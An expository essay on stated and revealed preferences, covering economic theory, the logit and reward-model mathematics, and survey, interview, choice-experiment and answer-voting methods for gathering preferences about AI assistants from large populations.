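# Collecting and combining stated and revealed preferences from large, diverse populations

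## What people say, what they choose, and what a preference model does with both

A person has a preference when she values one thing more than another. Researchers learn about preferences in two main ways. A stated preference is what a person says she wants or would choose, in a survey, an interview or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice she made, under assumptions about the options she had and the stability of her tastes. The distinction comes from economics, marketing and the social sciences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that researchers in these fields have long found that the two often diverge. Companies that build AI assistants now collect both kinds of evidence from large numbers of people. They train their systems on ratings of specific answers, and they invite users to describe on a settings page how they want the assistant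 to answer.

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant for work and has written in its settings that she wants short, factual answers. Occasionally the assistant shows her two answers to the same question and asks which she likes better. She keeps picking the longer one, particularly when it compliments her on the question. A model of her preferences could record the instruction, the choices, or both, and an assistant built on it would behave differently in each case.

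She is fictional, but her behaviour has some basis in data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much various qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. On average, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 88.7 out of 100. But among answers to the same prompt, features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people preferred answers that agreed with them, which is the nearest evidence for the woman's taste for compliments. She is still an extreme case, because PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback did give length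 less weight in their ratings, so a concrete request is some evidence of what a person will reward.

Several explanations fit her case, and each requires different records. She may not know what drives her choices. She may use "short" to mean something a word count misses, such as free of padding, so a long answer full of facts could still qualify. Or the length she wants may depend on the question, with one line for a date and a page for a tax problem. Chen and colleagues describe these possibilities in general terms and note that researchers rarely distinguish them.

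In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by choosing than by writing instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting the preferences into words. They often did not recognise which method worked better for them. This is some evidence for relying on choices, but it does not support a general rule that choices should override statements. The paper acknowledges that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two conflict.

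### Samuelson, Rothbard and the constancy of tastes

People tried to infer preferences from purchases before the term "revealed preference" existed. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, traces this approach to Jules Dupuit, who saw in 1844 that a person's demand curve for a good can be used to measure the satisfaction she gets from each additional unit, as long as the value of money to her stays constant. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone and so drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a person who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y over X from another set that contains both.

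The axiom lets analysts test whether someone's choices are consistent, and later economists built much more on it. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three things now called revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme that set out to rid economics of utility and ended up with tools for deriving utility functions from choices. The second is a rule that economists should accept only choices as evidence. The third is the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice, which Beck rejects, as do most philosophers of economics. Someone who builds a preference model can stay out of this dispute because she needs only the tools, which fit values to observed choices and use those values to predict choices in new situations.

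Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, also objected to the tools. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he gave the name "demonstrated preference" to the principle that an actual choice shows what the chooser preferred. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, he ranked the concert higher. Samuelson's approach is similar but, in Rothbard's account, also assumes that a constant scale of preferences underlies all of a person's actions, so that an analyst can map it by collecting many of them. Rothbard saw no reason for that assumption. An action reveals part of a person's ranking at that moment, and an analyst can't infer from it how the person will rank things a week later.

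Defenders of revealed preference answered that they assume only consistency, which any rational person displays. Rothbard, following Ludwig von Mises, replied that they had confused consistency with constancy. A person's preferences are consistent if she ranks A above C whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, and constant if she keeps the same ranking over time. A rational person's ranking can change. The philosopher David Gordon, defending Rothbard in the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*, sees no need to assume even that a person's preferences form a consistent order, because demonstrated preference concerns only the options before her at one time.

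Rothbard is right that one choice cannot show how long a taste will last. But predicting choices requires assuming that tastes last for some time. Otherwise, a thousand choices between long and short answers would not help predict the next one. Anyone who pools choices in a preference model therefore agrees with Samuelson to some degree. Rothbard's argument is still a reason to treat stability as an assumption about a particular period and to keep the date of every choice. McFadden points to a related assumption in the standard theory, that a person's tastes do not depend on her opportunities or her past choices. This assumption would fail for the woman if she had come to expect long answers after months of receiving them.

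Critics have also asked how much even a single choice demonstrates. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, repeats an example from the economist Bryan Caplan. Two people who sign a contract may have shown a preference for its terms, or merely for writing their names on the paper. Megger concludes that the concept of demonstrated preference gives an observer no certain knowledge of anyone's purposes, because only the person acting has access to her own intentions. Beck makes a similar point about beliefs with a case in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An analyst who recorded a liking for wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. An analyst also needs to know what the woman who picks the long answer believed she was choosing, because she may have read both answers and valued the detail, or skimmed them and assumed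 that more text meant more care.

AI research usually uses the terms "stated" and "revealed" preference, and "demonstrated preference" is not a standard term there. Chen and colleagues use the usual pair for people who rate AI answers, and *Alignment Revisited* applies it to language models, comparing the principles they articulate with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios. Here "demonstrated preference" is used in Rothbard's narrow sense, to mean the ranking shown by one actual choice at one moment, with no claim that it lasts. A "demonstrated preference method" is a broader procedure that presents people with concrete options and records both what they say and what they choose. Rothbard would have rejected the record of what they say. He counted questionnaires about abstract bundles of goods among the "most absurd procedures" in economics because, he argued, people value things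 differently when they talk about them than when they choose, and nothing guarantees that they are telling the truth.

### The random utility model

Suppose the woman chooses the long answer on Monday, then sees the same two answers on Thursday and chooses the short one. This violates the weak axiom. On Rothbard's view, she may have changed her mind in between, and there is nothing wrong with her choices. Most statistical work on choice assumes instead that her tastes stayed the same and that chance decided a close choice. Two choices are too few to show which explanation is right, but a long series can help. If she switches back and forth, chance is more likely, and if she moves steadily towards short answers, her taste has probably changed.

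The random utility model turns the idea of chance into arithmetic. Each option has a systematic value, V, plus a random term, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. The random term covers everything that the analyst has not measured, such as mood, haste or a phrase that happened to please. For two answers A and B, the woman picks A whenever the advantage of A in systematic value is larger than whatever advantage chance has given to B. To get a probability out of this, the analyst has to say how the random terms behave. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, gives the usual assumption: the terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic curve, and the result is the logit model, which is also known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce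 model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B)))

Here μ is the scale parameter, which multiplies the systematic values and is lower when answers are noisier. If A and B have the same value, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. As the gap between them grows, the probability of choosing the higher-valued option approaches 100% without reaching it, so even someone with a strong preference will sometimes pick the other option.

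Suppose the long answer, A, is worth 1 more to the woman than the short one, B. With μ = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so she chooses the long answer with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. Now suppose she makes her choices at the end of the day with half her attention, and μ falls to 0.5. Then exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and the probability drops to 1/1.61, or about 62%, even though her preference for the long answer hasn't changed. An analyst who sees 62% and assumes μ = 1 will solve the formula for the gap, get 0.5, and report that she cares half as much as she does, mistaking noisier choices for a weaker preference.

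The formula contains only the product of μ and the value gap, so a careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a mild one can produce identical records, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Comparing how strongly two people feel, or how strongly one person feels in a survey and in real life, requires further information or an assumption about noise. This is why the scale parameter matters so much when analysts estimate one model from both statements and choices.

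Analysts usually build V from the features of an option, each with its own weight, and they can estimate the ratios between these weights even when they don't know μ. Suppose every extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the value of an answer for the woman, and a compliment adds 0.4. An answer with 200 more words and a compliment is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 more, as in the example. If μ drops to 0.5 and the analyst ignores it, the estimated weights shrink to 0.15 and 0.2, but a compliment is still worth about 133 words. This works only if length and praise vary separately across the pairs. If every long answer she sees is also flattering, the analyst can't tell which of the two she is choosing, however much data there is.

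### Reward models and global preference models

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score AI outputs, and it usually uses the same formula. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, r, and the developers take the probability that a rater prefers A to be 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). They then adjust the model to make the judgments they collected as probable as possible. This is a binary logit fitted by maximum likelihood, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that the logit model is heavily used to learn reward functions from preference data. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty in training is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the rater picks A and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when the rater picks B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment to the scores. The finished scores guide the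 training of the assistant. The formula leaves out μ, which amounts to fixing it at 1 for everybody, so inattentive raters narrow the gaps between scores just as raters with weak preferences do. If longer answers tend to win the comparisons, scores will tend to rise with length, even if many of the raters would have said that they like brevity.

One person rarely makes enough choices to fit a model to that person alone. PRISM participants held a median of six conversations, too few for Chen and colleagues to estimate individual weights well. Developers therefore pool data from many people. The most ambitious form of pooling is a global preference model, a single statistical model fitted to data from many populations. It predicts how people rank options, and developers or officials use it to guide training or policy. A reward model is a global preference model when its raters come from many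 countries and developers use its scores to train an assistant for all of those countries.

Predicting what people will choose is different from deciding how an assistant should behave. Any score pooled from many raters depends on a rule for combining their judgments. In an ordinary fit, every comparison counts equally, so a rater who made a hundred comparisons has ten times the influence of one who made ten, even if nobody chose that weighting. The woman with the long answers raises the same difficulty on a small scale. A model fitted to her choices could predict them well, and an assistant trained on it would write at length and flatter her. We can't tell from the model's accuracy whether the assistant should do so, given what she wrote in the settings.

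### What each source can show

Surveys have an advantage when the options do not exist yet. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, gives the example of North American cities where nearly all the homes on offer are detached houses. From purchases there, an analyst can learn how households choose among detached houses, but very little about whether they would have liked something else. For this reason Hawkins disputes the common view that revealed preference is the "Gold Standard" and stated preference a last resort. Some preferences also cannot be expressed through any choice, such as a wish to win one lottery prize and not another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one way to learn about these is to ask. Gordon would answer that demonstrated preference was never meant to describe how people rank possible states of affairs. That answer is consistent,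 but it does not help a developer who wants to know how people would like the next version of an assistant to behave.

Choices have an advantage over stated preferences when something is at stake. The man who bought the shirt gave up five dollars, whereas survey respondents, as Hawkins puts it, "can say what they like in a survey". But people give up almost nothing in many of the choices that developers record. A click on the better of two answers is closer in this respect to a survey response than to a purchase. To interpret any choice, an analyst must also know the choice set, meaning the options that the person knew of and could have taken. Rothbard could say that the buyer preferred the shirt to every other use of the money without naming one, but an analyst using a logit model must specify the alternatives.

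A person can give reasons for her choices that a record of them does not contain, but her account may be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research in which people explained their choices by plausible theories of what should have mattered, and even explained choices they had not made. Habits show up in repeated behaviour whether or not the person has noticed them. The woman may sincerely deny that she picks long answers even though her record shows that she does. The record does not show whether she likes them or is merely used to them.

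| | What people say | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Options not yet on offer | Can show how people rank a described option; cannot show what they will do once it exists | Cannot show directly; a model can only extrapolate from existing options |
| Real costs | Cannot show that a person would bear the cost, since an answer usually commits her to nothing | Can show what she gave up, if the choice had a cost and the choice set is known |
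| Reasons | Can show what she believes her reasons are; cannot show that they moved her | Cannot show reasons; the same choice fits many beliefs and purposes |
| Habits | Can show only the habits she has noticed and is willing to report | Can show repeated behaviour; cannot by itself separate habit from liking |

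## Collecting stated preferences from many people

A researcher can let people answer in their own words or have them pick from a list. Open-ended answers may include wishes the researcher never thought of, but they are hard to count and compare. Picking from a list makes this easier but misses whatever the researcher left out. Several formats fall between these two, and the choice of format can change the results a great deal.

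### Free text

The least restrictive format lets people answer in their own words. Participants in the PRISM dataset were asked to imagine telling an AI model how to behave and to write two to five sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers, from 75 countries, by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% asking for it, followed by friendly, caring help at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

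People meant different things by truth, though. Most used words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to lay out every side and let them decide, while others wanted cited sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some wanted to hear unpopular claims they thought political correctness suppressed. An assistant that kept to expert consensus would please some of these people and annoy others.

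People disagreed on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. The question also invited people to describe how the AI should behave in different contexts, and some attached conditions to their wishes, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A single choice between two answers can't record a rule like that. It is unclear how common such conditions were, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give no count and call them frequent in the abstract but write "sometimes" in the findings.

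The box takes each person little effort, since the average answer ran to 40 words. Its main weakness is that we can't tell what an omission means. 49% of these people mentioned truthfulness unprompted, yet PRISM participants rated factual answers as very important on a slider. Many of those who left it out probably took it for granted or had something else on their minds, so the share who want it is surely higher than 49%.

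Someone also has to sort the answers into categories. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the first coder about as well, at 0.51 on the full set. But when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale let a model invent its own categories, the categories became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew.

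### Interviews led by an AI

When someone writes "be truthful" in a survey's text box, the researcher cannot ask what they meant. An interviewer can, but human interviewers cost too much for most studies with thousands of participants. Some companies now use language models instead. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer (Anthropic, 2025). Claude drafts an interview plan from a research goal, and human researchers edit it. Claude then talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts its follow-up questions to their answers. Afterwards, a researcher analyses the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool groups them by theme and counts how many people raised each theme.

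Anthropic tried the tool on 1,250 professionals and then, over one week in December 2025, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview. It heard from 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages, and published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The main wish was to do better work for 19%, personal growth or better wellbeing for 14%, help managing their lives for 14%, and more free time for 11%. When the interviewer asked about developments that would go against their values, 27% raised unreliability, 22% jobs and the economy, and 22% the loss of human autonomy. People raised 2.3 concerns on average.

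Many people first mentioned productivity, but talked about things like time with their families when Claude followed up by asking what that would make possible for them. A blank text box would have recorded only the first answer. The second answer isn't necessarily truer, though. A person who simply likes doing her job well may come up with a deeper aim because the interviewer seems to expect one.

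The percentages depend on counting rules too. Claude, which also sorted the transcripts, assigned each person any number of concerns but only one main hope, so someone who wanted both more money and more time with her children counted towards only one of the two. Claude counted 27% of people as concerned about unreliability based on their answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when it searched the whole interview for the subject.

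Anthropic acknowledges that it interviewed active Claude users, who already found the product worth using, and that it asked about hopes before concerns. Asking for a hope and then for what might spoil it could have produced one of the main findings, that hope and fear tend to go together in the same person. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to worry about depending on it. Anthropic replies that an effect of question order would be roughly equal across topics, whereas the pairings ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the baseline. Question order is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still affect some topics more than others.

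Respondents spend more time on an interview than on a survey question, and they disclose more. Anthropic's terms for interviews completed after March 23, 2026 allow the company to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. This makes the answers more useful to researchers, but it may make some people more guarded.

### Scales and lists

Rating an item on a scale takes a few seconds, so one person can give a number to each of dozens of items, including ones that few people would bring up by themselves. But a high rating requires no trade-off, so a person can call everything important, and some people agree with almost any statement in a survey. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may express the same feeling as another person's 9.

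For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The sample came from YouGov's online panel and was weighted to match the population. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms and rated how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64% of them, dependence on AI for thinking worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Anthropic counted every answer above the bottom point as worried, so these figures include both mild and severe worry.

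In the same survey, about 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it, the lowest share for any institution on the list.

In the survey, 64% of people were worried about job loss, but only 22% of the Claude users interviewed brought up jobs or the economy. Part of this gap comes from the difference between Claude users and the general public, but it is still large when the groups are more alike. Of the Americans in the survey who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, while about 25% of the North Americans interviewed brought up jobs or the economy. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to format, since it is easier to recognise a worry on a list than to come up with it in conversation.

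The hopes people stated also depended on the question. In the survey, people picked their top three from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases. In the interviews, only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, a category that included disease. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do *for them*, which invites a personal answer. A researcher studying whether people care more about medical research or their own workload could get either answer, depending on which question they asked.

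### Pairs, rankings and best-worst questions

Asking people to pick a top three forces them to leave something out. The simplest forced choice is a pairwise question, which asks which of two items is better. Answering takes little effort when the items are short, and choices can be compared even between people who use a rating scale differently. But each answer shows only which item the person preferred, not how strongly, why, or whether they liked either one.

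Best-worst questions collect more comparisons per screen. The respondent sees four items, for example, and marks the best and the worst. If she marks A as best and D as worst, we know that she prefers A to the other three, and prefers B and C to D. That settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. A full ranking would settle that too, but would require her to make a decision she may not care about. None of these formats shows which items she approves of, because a person who dislikes all four still has to mark one as best.

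OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'. The participants did not comment on the Spec directly.

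People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI drew up proposed changes from these disagreements, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Some of the 80% agreement may come from the model's training rather than the text of the Spec, because the Spec is open to interpretation and the model had already trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant. It notes that participants judged each case in isolation, for instance without weighing erotica for adults against the safety of children.

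In the same exercise, OpenAI collected ratings that help explain the rankings. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Some contradicted each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for Islamic context.

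To test whether the criteria predicted people's rankings, Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new answers, then had 982 people, some of them new to the study, rank those answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The scores matched the whole group's average ranking more often, agreeing on the order of about three pairs in four. The criteria thus capture part of what people value.

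### Discrete choice experiments

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly among options whose features the researcher varies. Unlike ratings, these choices can show how much of one feature people would give up for another. If someone rates both accuracy and privacy 9 out of 10, for example, researchers can't tell from the ratings whether that person would choose a more accurate assistant or a more private one.

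Suppose a researcher describes two AI assistants that differ in accuracy, waiting time and how long the company keeps conversations. Assistant B is the same in every task, and she varies assistant A. A large group of people makes these choices (the numbers are invented):

| Task | Assistant A | Assistant B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 of 100 answers correct, 30 seconds, kept 1 month | 90 of 100 answers correct, 5 seconds, kept 1 month | 50% |
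| 2 | 95 of 100 answers correct, 20 seconds, kept 1 month | Same | 60% |
| 3 | 95 of 100 answers correct, 20 seconds, kept 12 months | Same | 46% |

In task 1 the group splits evenly, so five more correct answers per hundred make up for 25 more seconds of waiting, or 5 seconds each. In task 2 the wait is 10 seconds shorter and the share choosing A rises to 60%. In the logit model, the difference in value between the two options is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Ten seconds are therefore worth 0.41, so one second is worth about 0.04 and one more correct answer per hundred about 0.2.

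Task 3 adds 11 months of data retention. The gap falls from 0.41 to ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, a drop of 0.57, or about 0.05 per month. Since one more correct answer per hundred is worth 0.2, people would accept about four more months of retention to get it. As with length and compliments, this ratio doesn't depend on the scale parameter.

The calculation assumes that the twelfth month of retention bothers people as much as the second, which may not be true. The result also describes the group and not necessarily anyone in it. A's share fell by 14 points between tasks 2 and 3, perhaps because everyone minds retention a little, or perhaps because a minority refuses any company that keeps conversations for a year and the others don't care. In the second case, the four-month figure describes nobody. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs many choices from each person. Real experiments therefore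 use more tasks, vary all the features and estimate the weights together.

Comparing detailed life stories takes effort. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had Americans read pairs of life stories, each usually three to five paragraphs long, and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death and other details in the stories. The median respondent took 2.2 minutes per choice, so six choices took about 13 minutes, roughly as long as one of Anthropic's interviews. The researchers dropped 19% of the first round's 3,746 completed surveys, mostly because people had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one choice.

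Even the careful respondents were inconsistent. Those who saw the same pair again four weeks later picked the same story 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Careful answers also can't make up for a researcher leaving out the feature respondents care about most, so it makes sense to run free-text questions or interviews first and use them to choose the features.

### Prices and probabilities

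If one of the features is a price, the same arithmetic gives willingness to pay. If each extra dollar of monthly subscription lowers an assistant's value by 0.1, and one more correct answer per hundred raises it by 0.2, then that improvement is worth $2 a month. A researcher can also ask people directly for the most they would pay, or whether they would pay a particular price. The yes-or-no question is easier to answer because it resembles an ordinary purchase, but each answer only shows whether the person's limit is above or below that price.

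Direct questions about money take little time but can be hard to answer. Someone who has only used free assistants may have no figure in mind and base her answer on the first price she sees. Someone who believes privacy is a right may answer zero, even though she cares about it a great deal. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. And a rich person can offer more than a poor person for something they want equally, so totals across countries give more weight to the preferences of the rich.

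Another way to make the question more precise is to ask people how likely they are to make a choice. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski pointed out that a yes-or-no answer about the future can reveal very little. Suppose 60% of people say that they will subscribe to an assistant next year, and each person says yes if she thinks her chance of subscribing is above 50% and no otherwise. Those who say yes may have chances anywhere from 50% to 100%, and those who say no anywhere from 0% to 50%. The share who will subscribe could then be as low as 0.6 × 50% = 30% or as high as 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, even if everyone judges her own chances correctly.

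Asking for a percentage removes this ambiguity. If the percentages people give are accurate, their average is the expected share of subscribers. A percentage also gives more information about each person than a choice does. Suppose the woman who keeps picking long answers says there is a 73% chance she would pick the long one next time. That percentage gives the size of the gap in value (about 1, as before) as well as its direction. She may also be uncertain because the question left things out, such as whether she will be in a hurry, and a choice made now would hide that uncertainty.

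The drawback is that people have to think in probabilities. Many round their answers to the nearest ten, and some say 50% when they have no idea. Abdel Haq and colleagues used complete life stories partly to avoid this problem, because people judge small changes in the risk of death poorly. Answering in percentages also doesn't prevent wishful thinking. For example, a person can still overestimate how often she will exercise next year.

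### Language models as stand-in respondents

All these formats take people's time, and some researchers have tried asking language models to answer instead. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories and told it to answer as an adult American. They weighted the human sample to match the US population. They also collected the model's choices before publishing any of the human results, so the findings couldn't have been in its training data.

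Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted a randomly chosen person's choice better than another person did, matching it about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because human choices are noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a respondent follows her true preference some of the time and otherwise picks at random. They found a correlation of 0.49 between people's first and repeated choices. Under their assumption, this is the probability that a respondent follows her preference both times, so she follows it each time with probability 0.7 (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and about 30% of human answers were in effect random. For the model, the figure was 9% without reasoning and 6% with it. People's tastes also differ. The researchers estimate that, with the noise removed, 20% of people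 prefer the less popular story in an average pair. A respondent who consistently gives the majority's answer will therefore predict other people's choices better than most of them can. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, though with standard errors of 12 and 13 percentage points.

The model did less well on trade-offs. Without reasoning, the value of a longer life relative to income was about 45% higher for the model than for people, and the value of avoiding hardship at work was about 30% lower. The human estimates are uncertain enough that these differences could be due to chance. With reasoning, the model's value for longevity was more than twice the human figure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The version with reasoning predicted choices better, so a researcher who checked only the predictions would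 have picked it even though its trade-offs were further from people's.

People's choices also depended slightly on which story came first. GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the opposite bias, about five times as strong. Asking a model more times won't remove such a bias, and because its answers vary so little, the results can look very precise while being wrong. Randomising the order helps with this bias, but researchers can find unexpected biases only by comparing the model with people.

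Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using models to test a survey before paying for a human sample, for example to find out which features matter enough to vary. This is sensible because the human answers would later reveal the model's mistakes. Replacing the human sample is much riskier. A model that follows the majority gives little information about the 20% who disagree, and some smaller OpenAI models matched people less well. The researchers also tried telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then her answers to eight questions about her attitudes. Neither made its choices meaningfully more like hers. They tested only Americans, but the result is a reason for caution about estimating differences between countries by telling a model which nationality to imitate.

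## Collecting choices from many people

A survey designer knows which options each person saw because she wrote them, but someone studying choices made outside surveys often knows only what people chose. A shop's records show that a customer bought one wine, but not which others she noticed. To infer her preferences, an analyst has to guess which wines she turned down.

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by setting up the choice themselves. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer long or short answers. She first fixes the choice set, here one long and one short answer to the same question. She continues the conversation from whichever answer the user picks, so the choice has consequences. She randomises which answer appears first. She logs the pick, both answers, their positions and any that failed to load. Then she fits a model, such as the logit, to the picks. The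 model would produce an estimate even if she had skipped one of the earlier steps, and she couldn't detect the omission from the estimate alone.

The main sources of choice data differ in how much of this a researcher controls:

| Source | What the person gives up | Who sets the options | What the record often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Money | The shop | Products the customer never noticed |
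| Platform behaviour | Time and attention | Software that selects items partly from her earlier clicks | What she would have picked from a wider selection |
| AI usage logs | Time, and sometimes a subscription fee | The user, within what the product can do | What she would have done without the assistant |
| Votes between AI answers | Almost nothing | The developer | Whether she read every answer |
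| Incentivised tasks | Money or an opportunity, with a known probability | The researcher | What she would do outside the experiment |

### Purchases, platforms and usage logs

In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) used an online wine retailer's sales records. They grouped the wines by region, grape and price, and inferred that a customer who bought from one group but not another preferred the first. But the customer may never have come across the second group, so wines that the shop promotes can look better liked than they are.

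To correct for this, Chen, Fuh and Tsai gave more weight to comparisons that customers rarely had the chance to make. Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of noticing one wine and a 10% chance of noticing another. If the two chances are independent, she notices both 5% of the time, so each comparison between them counts 20 times as much as one between wines that everybody notices. The method predicted purchases better than a ranking by popularity did, especially purchases of wines that were new to the customer. However, they estimated these chances from the wines' features and from which comparisons appeared in the data, not from a log of what each customer had seen, so the weights will be wrong if their model of exposure is wrong.

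On a streaming platform, the options a person sees also depend on what they chose before. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how recommender systems, the software that decides what to show each user, infer tastes from past behaviour. Someone who watches one crime drama is offered more and watches a few, so her record soon suggests a strong taste for crime dramas, partly because of what the system offered. Franklin and colleagues argue that this process can also change what she likes. A platform can reduce the distortion in her record by choosing a small share of recommendations at random and logging which ones they were. This won't stop her tastes from changing, and her clicks may still be a poor guide to what she would endorse.

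Users can ask AI assistants for almost anything, so it is hard to say what the choice set was. Anthropic (2026) studied anonymised conversations from November 2025 by having Claude answer set questions about them, such as whether the person was using it for work, study or personal reasons. Claude found over 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, the version for individual users. Fixing errors in software alone made up 6%. These figures cover what people ask Claude, but it is harder to learn from what they don't ask. Someone who never asks it about her health may distrust it, have a good doctor or not know that it could help.

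Changes in usage are hard to interpret too. The share of conversations in which people handed Claude a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic had added features such as file creation and memory in the meantime, and it acknowledges that these may have changed how people used the product, so the fall doesn't necessarily show that people had come to prefer working alongside the AI.

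People in richer countries use Claude more. Coursework is most common in the poorest countries, and personal use in the richest. A preference model fitted to the raw logs would therefore mostly reflect the countries where people use Claude heavily, and some of the apparent differences in national taste would be differences in what people use Claude for.

### Votes between AI answers

In a live vote, a user writes her own prompt, sees two or more answers to it and picks the best. The developer knows which answers she chose between, and the prompts are questions that people really have. But two users rarely vote on the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree or merely asked about different things.

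Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran an experiment of this kind. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, who wrote prompts and each time picked their favourite of four answers. One answer came from Meta's ordinary Llama model, one from a Llama model given a description of the participant, one from a version trained on all the PRISM ratings, and one from a version trained to adapt to the participant's own past ratings. The researchers hid the models' names and randomised the positions of the answers. They recorded the first choice before the conversations diverged, because after that participants' follow-up questions would have influenced the answers they were comparing.

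Participants picked the personally adapted version 31.8% of the time, the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. These figures exclude trials in which any model failed to produce a proper answer. Such errors affected 6.7% of all conversations, and an analyst without a log of them would have counted technical faults as dislikes.

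Even this design did not isolate what people were responding to, because answer length also affected their choices. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57, and the two versions trained on PRISM wrote longer answers than the others. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of both trained versions shrank, though the personally adapted one kept a significant lead over the ordinary model. Randomising positions doesn't control for length, so a developer who wants to know what else people like about a model has to vary length within each model's answers.

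Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the favourite from people's explicit judgements only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking among four models at random. A user might write more to a model because she enjoys talking to it, or because she keeps having to explain what she meant.

The order in which answers appear can produce a winner by itself. Suppose users of a voting site like answers A and B equally well on average but favour whichever comes first. They pick A 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the site shows A first in 80% of comparisons, A's overall share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, so A appears to win. If the site showed each answer first half the time, A would receive 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

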